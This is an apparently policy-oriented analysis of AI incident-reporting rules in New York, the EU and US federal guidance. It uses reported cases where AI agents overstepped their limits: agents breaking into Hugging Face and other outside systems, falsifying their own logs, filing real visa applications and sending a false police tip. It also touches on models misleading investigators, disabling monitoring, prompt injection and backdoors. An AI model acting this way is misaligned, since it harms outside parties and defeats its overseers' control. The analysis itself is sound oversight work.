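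New York appears to have given up a wider definition of a reportable incident. In September 2025 a spokesman for the bill's Senate sponsor told the San Francisco Public Press that reportable incidents "could also include events that haven't yet led to harm". Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the final statute, which uses California's thresholds of more than 50 people and $1 billion. Loss of control and theft of model weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. If the Hugging Face breach happened again in January, New York would probably receive no mandatory report of it either, unless officials interpreted deception broadly.

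New York's shorter deadline therefore helps less than it seems to. If the breach had been reportable and the clock had started on 20 July, when OpenAI learned of its agents' role, New York would have received a report by 23 July and California by 4 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before either deadline. The shorter deadline would matter more if a company wanted to keep an incident quiet. New York can also punish a late report more severely than California can. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists New York's fines as up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

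#### An agency that can write rules

The larger difference is who can revise the details. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's Department of Financial Services as having broad rulemaking and enforcement powers. The department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade and has a new office for AI, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The law firm Alston & Bird says the department is to set standards for incident reporting and publish a yearly report on AI safety.

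| What might change | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers and models the law covers | Legislature, after yearly recommendations | Legislature |
| The statutory definition of an incident | Legislature, with no scheduled review | Legislature |
| Detailed standards for reporting | Mostly the Legislature; the Office of Emergency Services runs the reporting channel | Department of Financial Services, by rule |
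| Acceptance of federal rules instead | Office of Emergency Services, by regulation | The department's AI office |

The department could not use a rule to delete the words "death or bodily injury" from the statute, but it could clarify much of the vaguer language without a vote in the legislature. For example, a rule could specify that an agent which falsifies its own logs while attacking an outside system shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers would then know that they had to report a breach like July's. How much further the department could go, for instance by demanding near-miss reports under its general powers, would depend on how a court interpreted those powers.

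The office is still very new and got its first full-time employee only in September, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. That month, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported that developers would have to register and follow guidelines from November. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, with a deadline of 1 January for large developers. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

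Matias and Zhang wrote their October memo in response to New York's new regulation. Besides objecting to computing thresholds, they warn that no standards exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents, so reports from different companies will be unreliable. They also think the RAISE Act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports less burdensome to file and setting strict rules on conflicts of interest. The department could address much of this through its standards and its portal. Matias and Zhang also want the reporting duty to cover everyone who adapts or hosts a model, but the department could not extend it that way because the statute limits the duty to frontier developers.

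Reinforcement learning can reward a model for misleading the people who test it or investigate an incident. No definition would solve this problem, and researchers have no reliable way to prevent it. A developer that bases its report on an agent's own account or logs may pass on false information without knowing it, so New York could ask companies which of their evidence comes from records the agent could not have changed.

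StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for a second law in New York. The law would give regulators more authority over how companies develop models, require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, and possibly limit companies' computing resources.

Illinois has also followed California's example with SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. Similar wording across states makes the laws easier for developers to follow, but it also repeats any mistake in each state. If California passes AB 1 and the other states do nothing, a company could have to report an escape to California within a day but not have to report it to New York at all. Each legislature would have to act to make the definitions match again.

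### Near misses, internal use and the case for a high threshold

GovAI's proposal to require companies to report near misses and incidents during internal use is aimed partly at state laws. SB 53 already covers part of this. Its definition of a frontier model includes models not for sale, and large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. But a summary need not mention a particular incident, so the Office could receive one from OpenAI without learning what happened on 5 July. The main obstacle to reporting such an event is the requirement for actual harm, rather than where it happened.

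GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to plan how to fix what went wrong, and someone would check that they had carried out the plan and share the lessons with other companies. METR and Redwood Research investigated the July breach only because OpenAI let them, and they agreed not to examine whether its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. (Mission Local gives a longer period for their study, 26 June to 13 July, than Forlini did.) Under a wider definition, the state would have received a report from OpenAI, but not an independent assessment of its safeguards or response.

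*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) takes a more gradual approach, treating SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for later laws. The report, which Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. It also counts how to sort incident reports among the choices that will shape the system for years. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which has to make some of those choices.

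They also describe a dilemma that supports keeping the threshold where it is for now. A government that acts too early may lock in a bad policy, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 had been in force for barely six months when the breach happened, which is not long to judge a law. But the dilemma applies less to reporting than to most other rules, because reports give the government the evidence it lacks. If the threshold is too low, officials will waste time on trivial reports and can raise it, whereas they may not find out if it is too high.

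The Office argues that SB 53 is about catastrophes and shouldn't become a general cybersecurity law. Other laws cover ordinary breaches. Merken and Scarcella point out that all 50 states require companies, including AI companies, to notify people when certain personal data leaks. But those laws are meant to tell people what was taken, and the state needs to know how an agent got out and whether it could happen again.

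The objection about volume is stronger, because the Office must review every incident report from a developer, including the minor ones. The reports also describe weaknesses that attackers could exploit, so each extra one needs protecting. These are good reasons not to require a report every time a model misbehaves in a test, but they are less convincing as reasons not to require reports of incidents like those of summer 2026. CalMatters counted dozens of disclosed loss-of-control incidents in recent months, and one office can read that many short reports.

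California could start by requiring reports of one observable event, a model gaining unauthorised access to a system outside its task, whether or not anyone is hurt. Most odd behaviour in tests would not have to be reported. Letting an agency widen the definition later would probably meet the same resistance that led to the attorney general losing his power in 2025. Adding "critical safety incident" to the Department of Technology's yearly list should be easier, because the Legislature would keep the final decision.

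## The European Union's duty to reassess its guidance

California requires a yearly review of who must report AI incidents, but not of what counts as an incident. The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to requiring both. It requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to issue guidance on reporting serious incidents by 2 August 2025 and to assess that guidance regularly afterwards. The Commission published a draft eight weeks after the deadline, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

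The guidance covers only the reporting duty in Article 73 of the Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems. These are systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and power supply, or as safety parts of products such as lifts and toys. A separate reporting duty in Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the details. According to Wei and Heim, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

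### What Article 73 requires

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

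The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for product safety) in the country where the incident happened. It must do so as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the harm, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A provider that is still investigating can send an incomplete first report.

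*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that this definition is based mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses.

Article 73(7) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to write guidance, which "shall be assessed regularly". It doesn't set an interval for these assessments or name any event that would trigger one. It also doesn't require the Commission to publish an assessment or to change the guidance afterwards.

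Guidance cannot change the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission may amend some parts of the Act by itself, such as the computing threshold for general-purpose models, through "delegated acts" that take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. But changing the definition or the deadlines in Article 73 takes a new law. The first full review of the Act is due in August 2029.

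### The draft of September 2025

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) mostly explains vague words in the statute. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it as intended, and the damage should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price. A disruption is irreversible if, for example, it destroys records that nobody can reconstruct or equipment that takes years to replace. A company that uses a high-risk system (a "deployer" in the Act) must tell the provider about a serious incident "immediately", which under the draft means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer must take over the provider's duties.

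The draft also clarifies the ban on tampering with evidence. Under the Act, a provider must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect later findings about an incident's cause. The draft applies this rule to overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. This is useful for incidents with AI agents, because the logs may be the only record of what happened.

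The draft narrows the law on fundamental rights. The statute does not say that a breach of these obligations has to be serious, but the Commission would require reports only of breaches that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale. The Commission says authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. A recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity would still count. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an article written before the Act was final, had already raised the question of how to apply the threshold for "serious" uniformly. The draft makes this easier for property, where it gives a percentage, than for rights, where it gives only examples.

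The draft's treatment of critical infrastructure is confusing. Under one passage, providers should treat an irreversible disruption as a serious incident if an operator has reported it under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. Another passage limits AI Act reports on systems for power, gas, water and traffic to violations of fundamental rights, because NIS2 and another directive already require reports on disruption. Under that second passage, the two-day deadline would apply to few incidents. NIS2 requires an early warning sooner, within 24 hours, but from the infrastructure's operator, such as a power grid company. The developer of an AI system that caused a blackout might not have to report it to anyone.

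The draft was clearly unfinished. Several lists end in a bracketed ellipsis, a sentence on when to contact certification bodies stops at the colon, and the section on the Commission's own role is a one-line note about an alert system. The draft also twice puts off explaining how Article 73 fits with other reporting laws, the subject on which the Commission most wanted help. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave the public six weeks, until 7 November, to send comments and examples of how the reporting regimes interact.

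The guidance hardly covers AI agents. Its list of possible incidents includes "unexpected system behaviour", which is broad enough to cover an agent that goes beyond its task. But in all four examples of indirect harm, an AI system misjudges a patient, a borrower or a job applicant, and a doctor or company relies on the result. A provider would learn little from these examples about what to do if its system had broken into another company.

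### The postponement to December 2027

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed most of the EU's rules on high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules were due to start. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 to safety parts of products. Legislators blamed late technical standards and member states that had not set up their authorities in time. Consultations had also shown that companies needed more clarification on how to comply.

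Article 73's duty to report has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the section of the Act that determines which systems are high-risk. Until that section applies, the duty has no high-risk systems to cover, so in practice it also starts in December 2027.

Even then, many systems will be exempt. The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the new start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A credit-scoring system launched in 2026 and left largely unchanged could cause a serious incident in 2029 without its provider having to report it under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. AI systems are often updated, so the number of exempt systems may fall quickly, but companies and regulators will probably disagree over which updates are significant.

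The Omnibus also made parts of the draft guidance wrong before the Commission finished it. The draft lists machinery among the products Article 73 covers, but the Omnibus moved machinery out of that group and required the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. Under the draft, providers send every report to a national authority, but some must now report to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. One example is a company that builds a high-risk recruitment tool on its own general-purpose model.

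In the Omnibus, legislators set new deadlines for guidance on monitoring products after sale (2 September 2027) and for guidelines on AI in regulated products (1 August 2027), but they left the Article 73 deadline for incident reporting guidance at August 2025. The Commission is therefore 16 months late with guidance on a duty that will have no practical effect for another year.

The delay gives the Commission time to correct the draft and add examples involving AI agents before anyone has to rely on it. The Commission is already preparing other material for December 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it is taking comments until 15 January on a template for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights, almost eleven months before companies must use it.

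### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The duty for general-purpose models was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2025. It covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of California's threshold, so the EU duty can apply to models that California's law does not cover. Providers must track and document serious incidents, and report relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities.

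Article 55 gives no number of days. The numbers are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts completed on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the date in the Act. Its chapter on safety and security contains ten commitments, and Commitment 9 is about serious incidents. A company that signs the Code promises to send a first report within these limits:

| Event | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, general-purpose models |
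|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when a company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. The company must update its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

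The five-day category is the important addition, because the Act's list of harms has nothing like it. It includes cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights, and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. Companies therefore have a recognisable event to report, even when it is hard to say whether anyone's property was seriously harmed.

The Commission has also published a form for these reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the form states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This offers companies some reassurance, but it is not a safe harbour from fines.

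### Who can amend the Code

The Commission cannot simply rewrite the Code. Under Article 56, the AI Office is to "encourage and facilitate" its review and adaptation "as appropriate", and the Act sets no interval for this. Drafting the first edition took about ten months and involved working groups with hundreds of participants. Companies join by signing, so a stricter edition would presumably bind only those that accepted it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the first edition. Meta refused in 2025, so it was bound by Article 55 but not by the Code's deadlines.

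The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. The Commission could have used this power to apply the deadlines to companies like Meta. Legislators reasoned that codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a signatory is complying with the law. The Commission must still regularly monitor whether the Code meets its objectives and publish its assessment of whether the Code is adequate. If the Code is inadequate, the Commission can adopt common rules in its place. Replacing the Code would be a drastic way to fix one definition, but the threat might persuade companies to agree to a revision.

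There is little sign of a revision so far. The AI Office and its advisers have been working on how to interpret and enforce the existing text. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, explains how companies should carry out Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. Officials presented a review of recent AI capabilities and incidents to two advisory bodies in November, but Uuk mentions no plan to amend the reporting chapter in the meeting summaries.

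### The Hugging Face incident under both duties

Article 73 did not apply when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because its start date was three weeks away and an agent built to test hacking skills does not belong to any of the high-risk categories. That leaves Article 55 as the provision that could apply.

OpenAI informed the AI Office of the breach, but legal commentators disagree about whether it had to. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article for a training company, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required a report even in this case. The legal texts leave room for both views because the answer depends on which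 models were involved and what harm they did.

#### The models

Article 55 applies to providers that put general-purpose models on the EU market. The Act's definition of such a model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Another provision exempts all research and testing before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. Either provision could exclude the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack. The agents ended up acting in the real world, but OpenAI had not planned a real-world test, so the exception for such tests probably does not apply.

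The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, however, support a broad reading. They treat everything a provider develops from the same large initial training run as a single model, both before and after release. The duty therefore covered OpenAI's research model if it came from the same run as a product on the market. The duty would also apply if one of the other models in the attack was already on sale. The Act's preamble also supports a broad reading, because it states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

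#### The harm

The breach fits the Act's list of harms poorly. Nobody was hurt, and a hosting site's internal datasets are hardly critical infrastructure like a power station. Hugging Face probably suffered no serious harm to property either, since its public models were apparently intact. If the agents obtained personal data, the closest match is a violation of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. But the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 would count only large-scale interference with rights.

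But the draft does not govern Article 55, and it acknowledges that the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, not for models. For models, it refers providers to the Code and to the Commission's guidelines. The Code, which OpenAI had signed, lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and the July attack was clearly one. Herbosch and Bastians are therefore probably right that the breach was reportable, as long as the models were covered. Hennis's doubt is still reasonable, because a voluntary code cannot add a new kind of harm to a statute. A court might decide that the five-day limit applies only to breaches that also cause one of the four listed harms.

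If the Code's limit applied, OpenAI had until 25 July to send a first report, five days after it learned that its agents were probably behind the break-in. The rule might have been more useful after the internal compromise of 5 July. If that already counted as a serious breach, and OpenAI knew that day that its agents were responsible, the first report was due on 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. The AI Office could then have asked why the tests had resumed, though it could not have ordered OpenAI to do anything, because its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August.

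### Future incidents that companies may not have to report

The second half of Herbosch and Bastians's argument is easier to support. Small changes in the facts of the July breach would weaken the duty to report it or remove it:

| Change to the facts | Duty to report under Article 55 |
|---|---|
| A model already on the market carries out the whole attack | Probable for a company that has signed the Code |
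| The attacker is a prototype from a new training run, and no model from that run is on the market | Doubtful, because of the exemption for research and testing |
| The developer has not signed the Code | Doubtful unless the attack causes one of the four listed harms |
| The developer stops the agents inside its own network | Doubtful, because a breach with no outside victim may not be serious |

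Prototypes are the most worrying case because a developer's newest model is likely to be its most capable and least tested. If one escaped, the developer might not have to report it in the EU, because the model is a prototype, or in California, if nobody was hurt.

Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports another case like the July attack, in which a Google Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials. Google had signed the Code, so the five-day limit could apply. But an outsider cannot tell whether Google had to report the incident to the AI Office without knowing which training run the model came from and how serious the access was. The EU says its existing rules are enough, but legal experts told Soares they were unsure how far the regulators' powers reach.

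The Commission's questions suggest that the reports it receives are incomplete. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk. It might have asked partly to check what it already knew, but if the reporting system worked well, the AI Office would already have had the number of serious incidents. At the end of that month, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after their AI breaks out. Their description largely fits the EU too, despite its binding reporting duty, because each developer makes the first judgement about whether its model is covered and whether a breach is serious.

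Information requests are a reasonable stopgap. The Commission can send one without amending anything, and since August it has been able to fine companies that give false answers. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders that calls for the Commission to follow up these requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. Its signatories, who include members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, also want the EU to be able to check companies' declarations about themselves. But requests work only after the Commission learns of an incident. They also don't provide the independent investigation and routine sharing of lessons that GovAI finds missing from the EU's rules.

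### What the word "regularly" has achieved

The duty to assess the Article 73 guidance regularly has not led to a revision, though the Commission has not technically broken it because there is no final guidance to assess. The Commission did miss the deadline in paragraph 7, with no visible consequence. The duty to assess has no deadline, so it is even easier to put off, because nobody can say when the Commission has failed to meet it.

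The duty to monitor the Code regularly can be judged more fairly, because the Code has been in use for 16 months and several signatories disclosed incidents in the second half of 2026 that raise doubts about its scope. The Commission has responded by questioning companies and issuing advice on other chapters, but it has apparently not proposed amending Commitment 9. It may be too early to expect a proposal, since the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August and it would be sensible to read the companies' answers before rewriting the rules. Still, it has not publicly committed to a date for deciding, so outsiders cannot tell whether a careful review is under way.

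The EU has changed its legislation faster than it has finished its guidance, although guidance is supposed to be easier to change. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law about eight months later, after votes in Parliament and among the member states. The guidance needed neither vote, but it is still a draft after more than 14 months. Legislators had a strong reason to hurry, because expensive duties would have started in August 2026 if they had done nothing. Once they postponed those duties, the Commission had even less reason to finish the guidance.

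The Commission could make the duty more useful without changing the Act by stating the date of the next assessment in the final guidance and publishing the result of that assessment. It could also consider the rules for models and high-risk systems together, since the draft on Article 73 has no category for the cyberattacks that the Code lists. If the Commission waits until December 2027 and then issues the draft largely unchanged, the examples will be more than two years old when companies first need them.

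## US federal guidance on AI control incidents in 2026

On 16 October 2026, 87 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, three US agencies published guidance on AI agents that break their operators' limits. The agencies had no legal deadline, unlike the European Commission, which missed one for its guidance on AI incidents. Companies do not have to follow the US guidance. But a week earlier, a White House task force had told AI developers that they must report incidents immediately, although Fischer and Presta find that no US federal law clearly requires them to.

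### From the accord to the guidance

On 29 September, the White House published a voluntary accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. (Fischer and Presta list xAI, the AI developer that SpaceX bought, instead of SpaceX.) The companies promised to impose four layers of controls and audits, but the accord is not legally binding.

On 3 October the press reported that the administration was creating a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It would have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Despite that headline, the task force began by demanding more from AI companies.

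The reason was Anthropic's disclosure in October of several unintended actions that its models had taken during tests. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes the one that caught the government's attention. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

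On 9 October the task force told developers to report any incident with their models immediately and to repair the damage quickly. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa applications prompted this demand, and calls it a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI firms. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

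The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter and put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for AI laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. NIST published the key practices the next day with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects sensitive government systems.

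Three agencies could hardly have written and cleared the guidance in the week after the task force's demand. NIST had held a workshop on AI incidents in May, and the summer's breaches gave it plenty of new examples, so work on the guidance probably began before the visa applications became public. The visa case explains the task force's demand, but the guidance is more likely a response to the summer's breaches as a whole.

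### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Companies that deploy such agents may use them too. The practices depend on a new term, the "SI control incident", which has three parts:

- one or more AI agents take significant actions
- neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agents to take them
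- the actions compromise a policy, control or security measure, stated or implied, by which the operator defined the task or kept people in charge

A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it may or may not affect anyone outside the organisation. The definition therefore covers incidents with prototypes before release and incidents that do no external damage, both of which most of the laws in the earlier sections leave out. It also improves on the working definitions NIST took to its workshop because it clearly covers the 5 July compromise of an internal software service at OpenAI, which they might have excluded.

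A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near misses can reveal weaknesses in safeguards before those weaknesses cause an incident. Hoefer adds that collected near-miss reports could show which failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which alarming events in tests rarely lead to harm. Officials would need the same information to decide when to revise the guidance.

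#### Why an attacker's instructions do not count

An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads (prompt injection), or build a backdoor into a model so that it misbehaves on a secret signal. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed, so they do not regard those actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

The distinction is useful because the two kinds of event need different remedies. After a prompt injection, defenders have to find out how the attacker reached the agent and close that route. If nobody told the agent to act as it did, its developer has to work out why it did so, and the cause may lie in its training. Counting the two together would also make it harder to see whether agents are exceeding their limits on their own more often.

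The drawback is that an organisation has to know the cause before it can classify the event. Hugging Face, for example, did not know whose model had attacked it when it disclosed the July breach. A company whose own agent starts behaving strangely may need days to rule out a hidden instruction, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to wait until then before reporting. A short first notice that leaves the cause open would avoid this problem, as it does in cybersecurity.

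The agencies define an uninstructed action as one that neither the operator nor an adversary directed, but an agent's ordinary users are often neither. If a customer innocently asks a shop's agent for something outside its permitted task and the agent complies, the action counts as uninstructed even though the customer asked for it. This is probably the right result, because the operator's limit failed, but some companies will read "uninstructed" differently.

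#### The difference from a cybersecurity incident

In a control incident, an AI system is the source of the problem, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or the information on it. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's system without being told to. Control incidents can also happen without hacking. NIST, NSA and CISA give the examples of agents that move physical equipment, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation.

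This resolves a problem with SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to cyber incidents, in which every example begins with an attacker. OpenAI could have rightly treated the July breach as a control incident, and Hugging Face could have rightly treated it as a cybersecurity incident.

### The visa applications under the definitions

Anthropic's model fits most parts of the definition easily. It was acting as an agent, because it looked for a website and submitted forms there. According to Hoefer, nobody had told it to use the real form, and no attacker was involved. Anthropic had intended the model to use a practice copy, so submitting the real form went beyond the task's scope. The definition includes implicit limits, so this holds even if the model's instructions never mentioned the live website.

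It is less certain whether the action was "significant". Somebody at the State Department may have had to deal with 20 incomplete applications, but the department processed none and lost no data. But the model repeatedly entered a live government process under false pretences, starting in May and continuing into August. Hoefer thinks the case looks a lot like a control incident, and unauthorised contact with an outside party is one of the agencies' own examples. If somebody had stopped the model after it opened the live form but before it submitted anything, the event would have been a near miss.

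Filing bogus applications on an official website was probably not a cybersecurity incident. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the older federal definition includes breaches of "acceptable use policies", but Hoefer's view that this was not a conventional intrusion is the more natural reading.

Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The table applies the definitions to both cases, to OpenAI's timeline and to an invented example.

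| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious network activity by OpenAI's test agents, 27 June | At least a near miss | Unclear |
| The agents compromise an internal service at OpenAI, 5 July | Yes | Probably |
| The agents break into Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's model files 20 visa applications | Probably | Probably not |
| Anthropic's model sends a false tip to the police | Probably | Probably not |
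| A hidden instruction makes a shop's agent leak customer data (invented) | No | Yes |

The other US texts would not have required anyone to report the visa applications or the police tip either. Nobody was hurt, so the incidents do not meet California's threshold for loss of control, and the 2022 Act deals with cyberattacks. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the state laws.

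Under the definition, the visa applications could count as one control incident or several. The choice can affect how soon problems are fixed, as well as the statistics. If Anthropic had found and reported the first application in May as a separate incident, it would have had a reason to fix the test before August.

### A definition that depends on the operator's limits

Definitions that list specific model behaviours go out of date when models learn to do something new. NIST, NSA and CISA avoided this by defining a control incident by the limits an operator sets for its agents. If an agent gets around those limits in a new way in 2028, that will still be a control incident. When an operator changes what its agents may do, the set of reportable events changes too, without the government having to edit the guidance.

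The weakness is that operators who set fewer limits have fewer incidents to report. A company that lets its test agents use the open internet freely would have less to report than one that forbids it, even if both companies' agents behave identically. Counting implicit limits helps, because an operator cannot plausibly claim that breaking into another company was within the task, but it helps less when reasonable people disagree about what the task allowed.

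The definition of "significant" will need more work. The agencies say that severity may depend on what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, and that some of the practices may apply only to more severe incidents. They list severity scores as an area for future work. In the meantime, they advise each organisation to set its own indicators, criteria and scores for incidents and near misses. Two companies could therefore score the visa applications very differently, and officials comparing their reports would see differences in scoring more than differences between the models.

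The document is labelled version 1.0, and the agencies expect the details of how organisations apply it to keep changing as new technical solutions appear. The agencies can revise it without a vote in Congress, but the same was true of SP 800-61, which NIST left unchanged for more than twelve years. Unlike NIST after 2012, the agencies have a specific reason to produce a second version, because the severity scores are unfinished.

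#### Two versions of the definition

A definition can also become unreliable when agencies describe it differently elsewhere. In a press release of 20 October, NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions by agents "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". The definition in the guidance requires no impact outside the organisation and refers to the operator's limits, not the user's intent.

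If a test agent switches off its monitoring tool and an engineer notices before anything else happens, this is a control incident under the guidance, because the agent compromised a measure for human oversight. Someone who read only the press release could reasonably conclude that it had no real-world impact. The press release does not override the guidance, but busy staff are more likely to read the shorter document. NSA could correct its page in a day.

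### Legal force, recipient, deadline and penalty

The task force said that developers "must" disclose incidents, a word that normally implies a legal requirement. In January 2024, the Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act to send AI developers a mandatory survey, and a similar order could have asked about control incidents. The task force instead seems to rely on political pressure, which may work with the six companies that signed the accord, since they deal with the government constantly. It is less likely to work with a small testing company or a foreign developer.

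The guidance could also gain legal force in California if the state's Office of Emergency Services accepted it as an alternative to SB 53's reporting rules. But its key practices cover more incidents than California's definition, so developers would have little reason to choose the guidance.

#### Where to send a report

Under the last three of the ten practices, which concern reporting, organisations should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer describes channels for sending information on incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. The task force asked Michael to design another process, and CISA has a general web form for cyber incidents. A developer that wants to cooperate therefore has several places to report to.

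The task force and the key practices also cover different events. The task force is interested in all kinds of incidents with advanced models, including jailbreaks, in which a person talks a model out of its safety rules. The key practices exclude anything an adversary instructed a model to do, so a serious jailbreak would be relevant to the task force but wouldn't count as a control incident. Reporting would be easier for companies if one office took every report and passed it on to whoever needed it.

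Who receives the reports may also affect how frank they are. NIST writes standards and cannot fine AI developers, so a company might see a report to it as a contribution to research. The company might be more guarded with the Pentagon, which buys AI and may have its own opinions about a supplier. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely succeed at both teaching lessons and assigning responsibility, which suggests that Michael's process should be separate from the other channels, at least for near misses.

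None of this helps when the affected party is abroad. One of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

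Developers also need information from victims. OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the July breach only while investigating something else. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set up channels for receiving reports of control incidents from outsiders. These channels might improve early detection more than another government form would, because the victim is often the first to notice an incident.

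#### What "immediately" means

The task force wants disclosure "immediately", but applying that standard requires a starting point from which to measure delay. Anthropic's model sent the false police tip in July, and the company detected it in late September and notified the police department in early October. The notification came at most a few weeks after detection, and perhaps only days, but Philadelphia police measured from the tip itself and criticised a delay of roughly two months.

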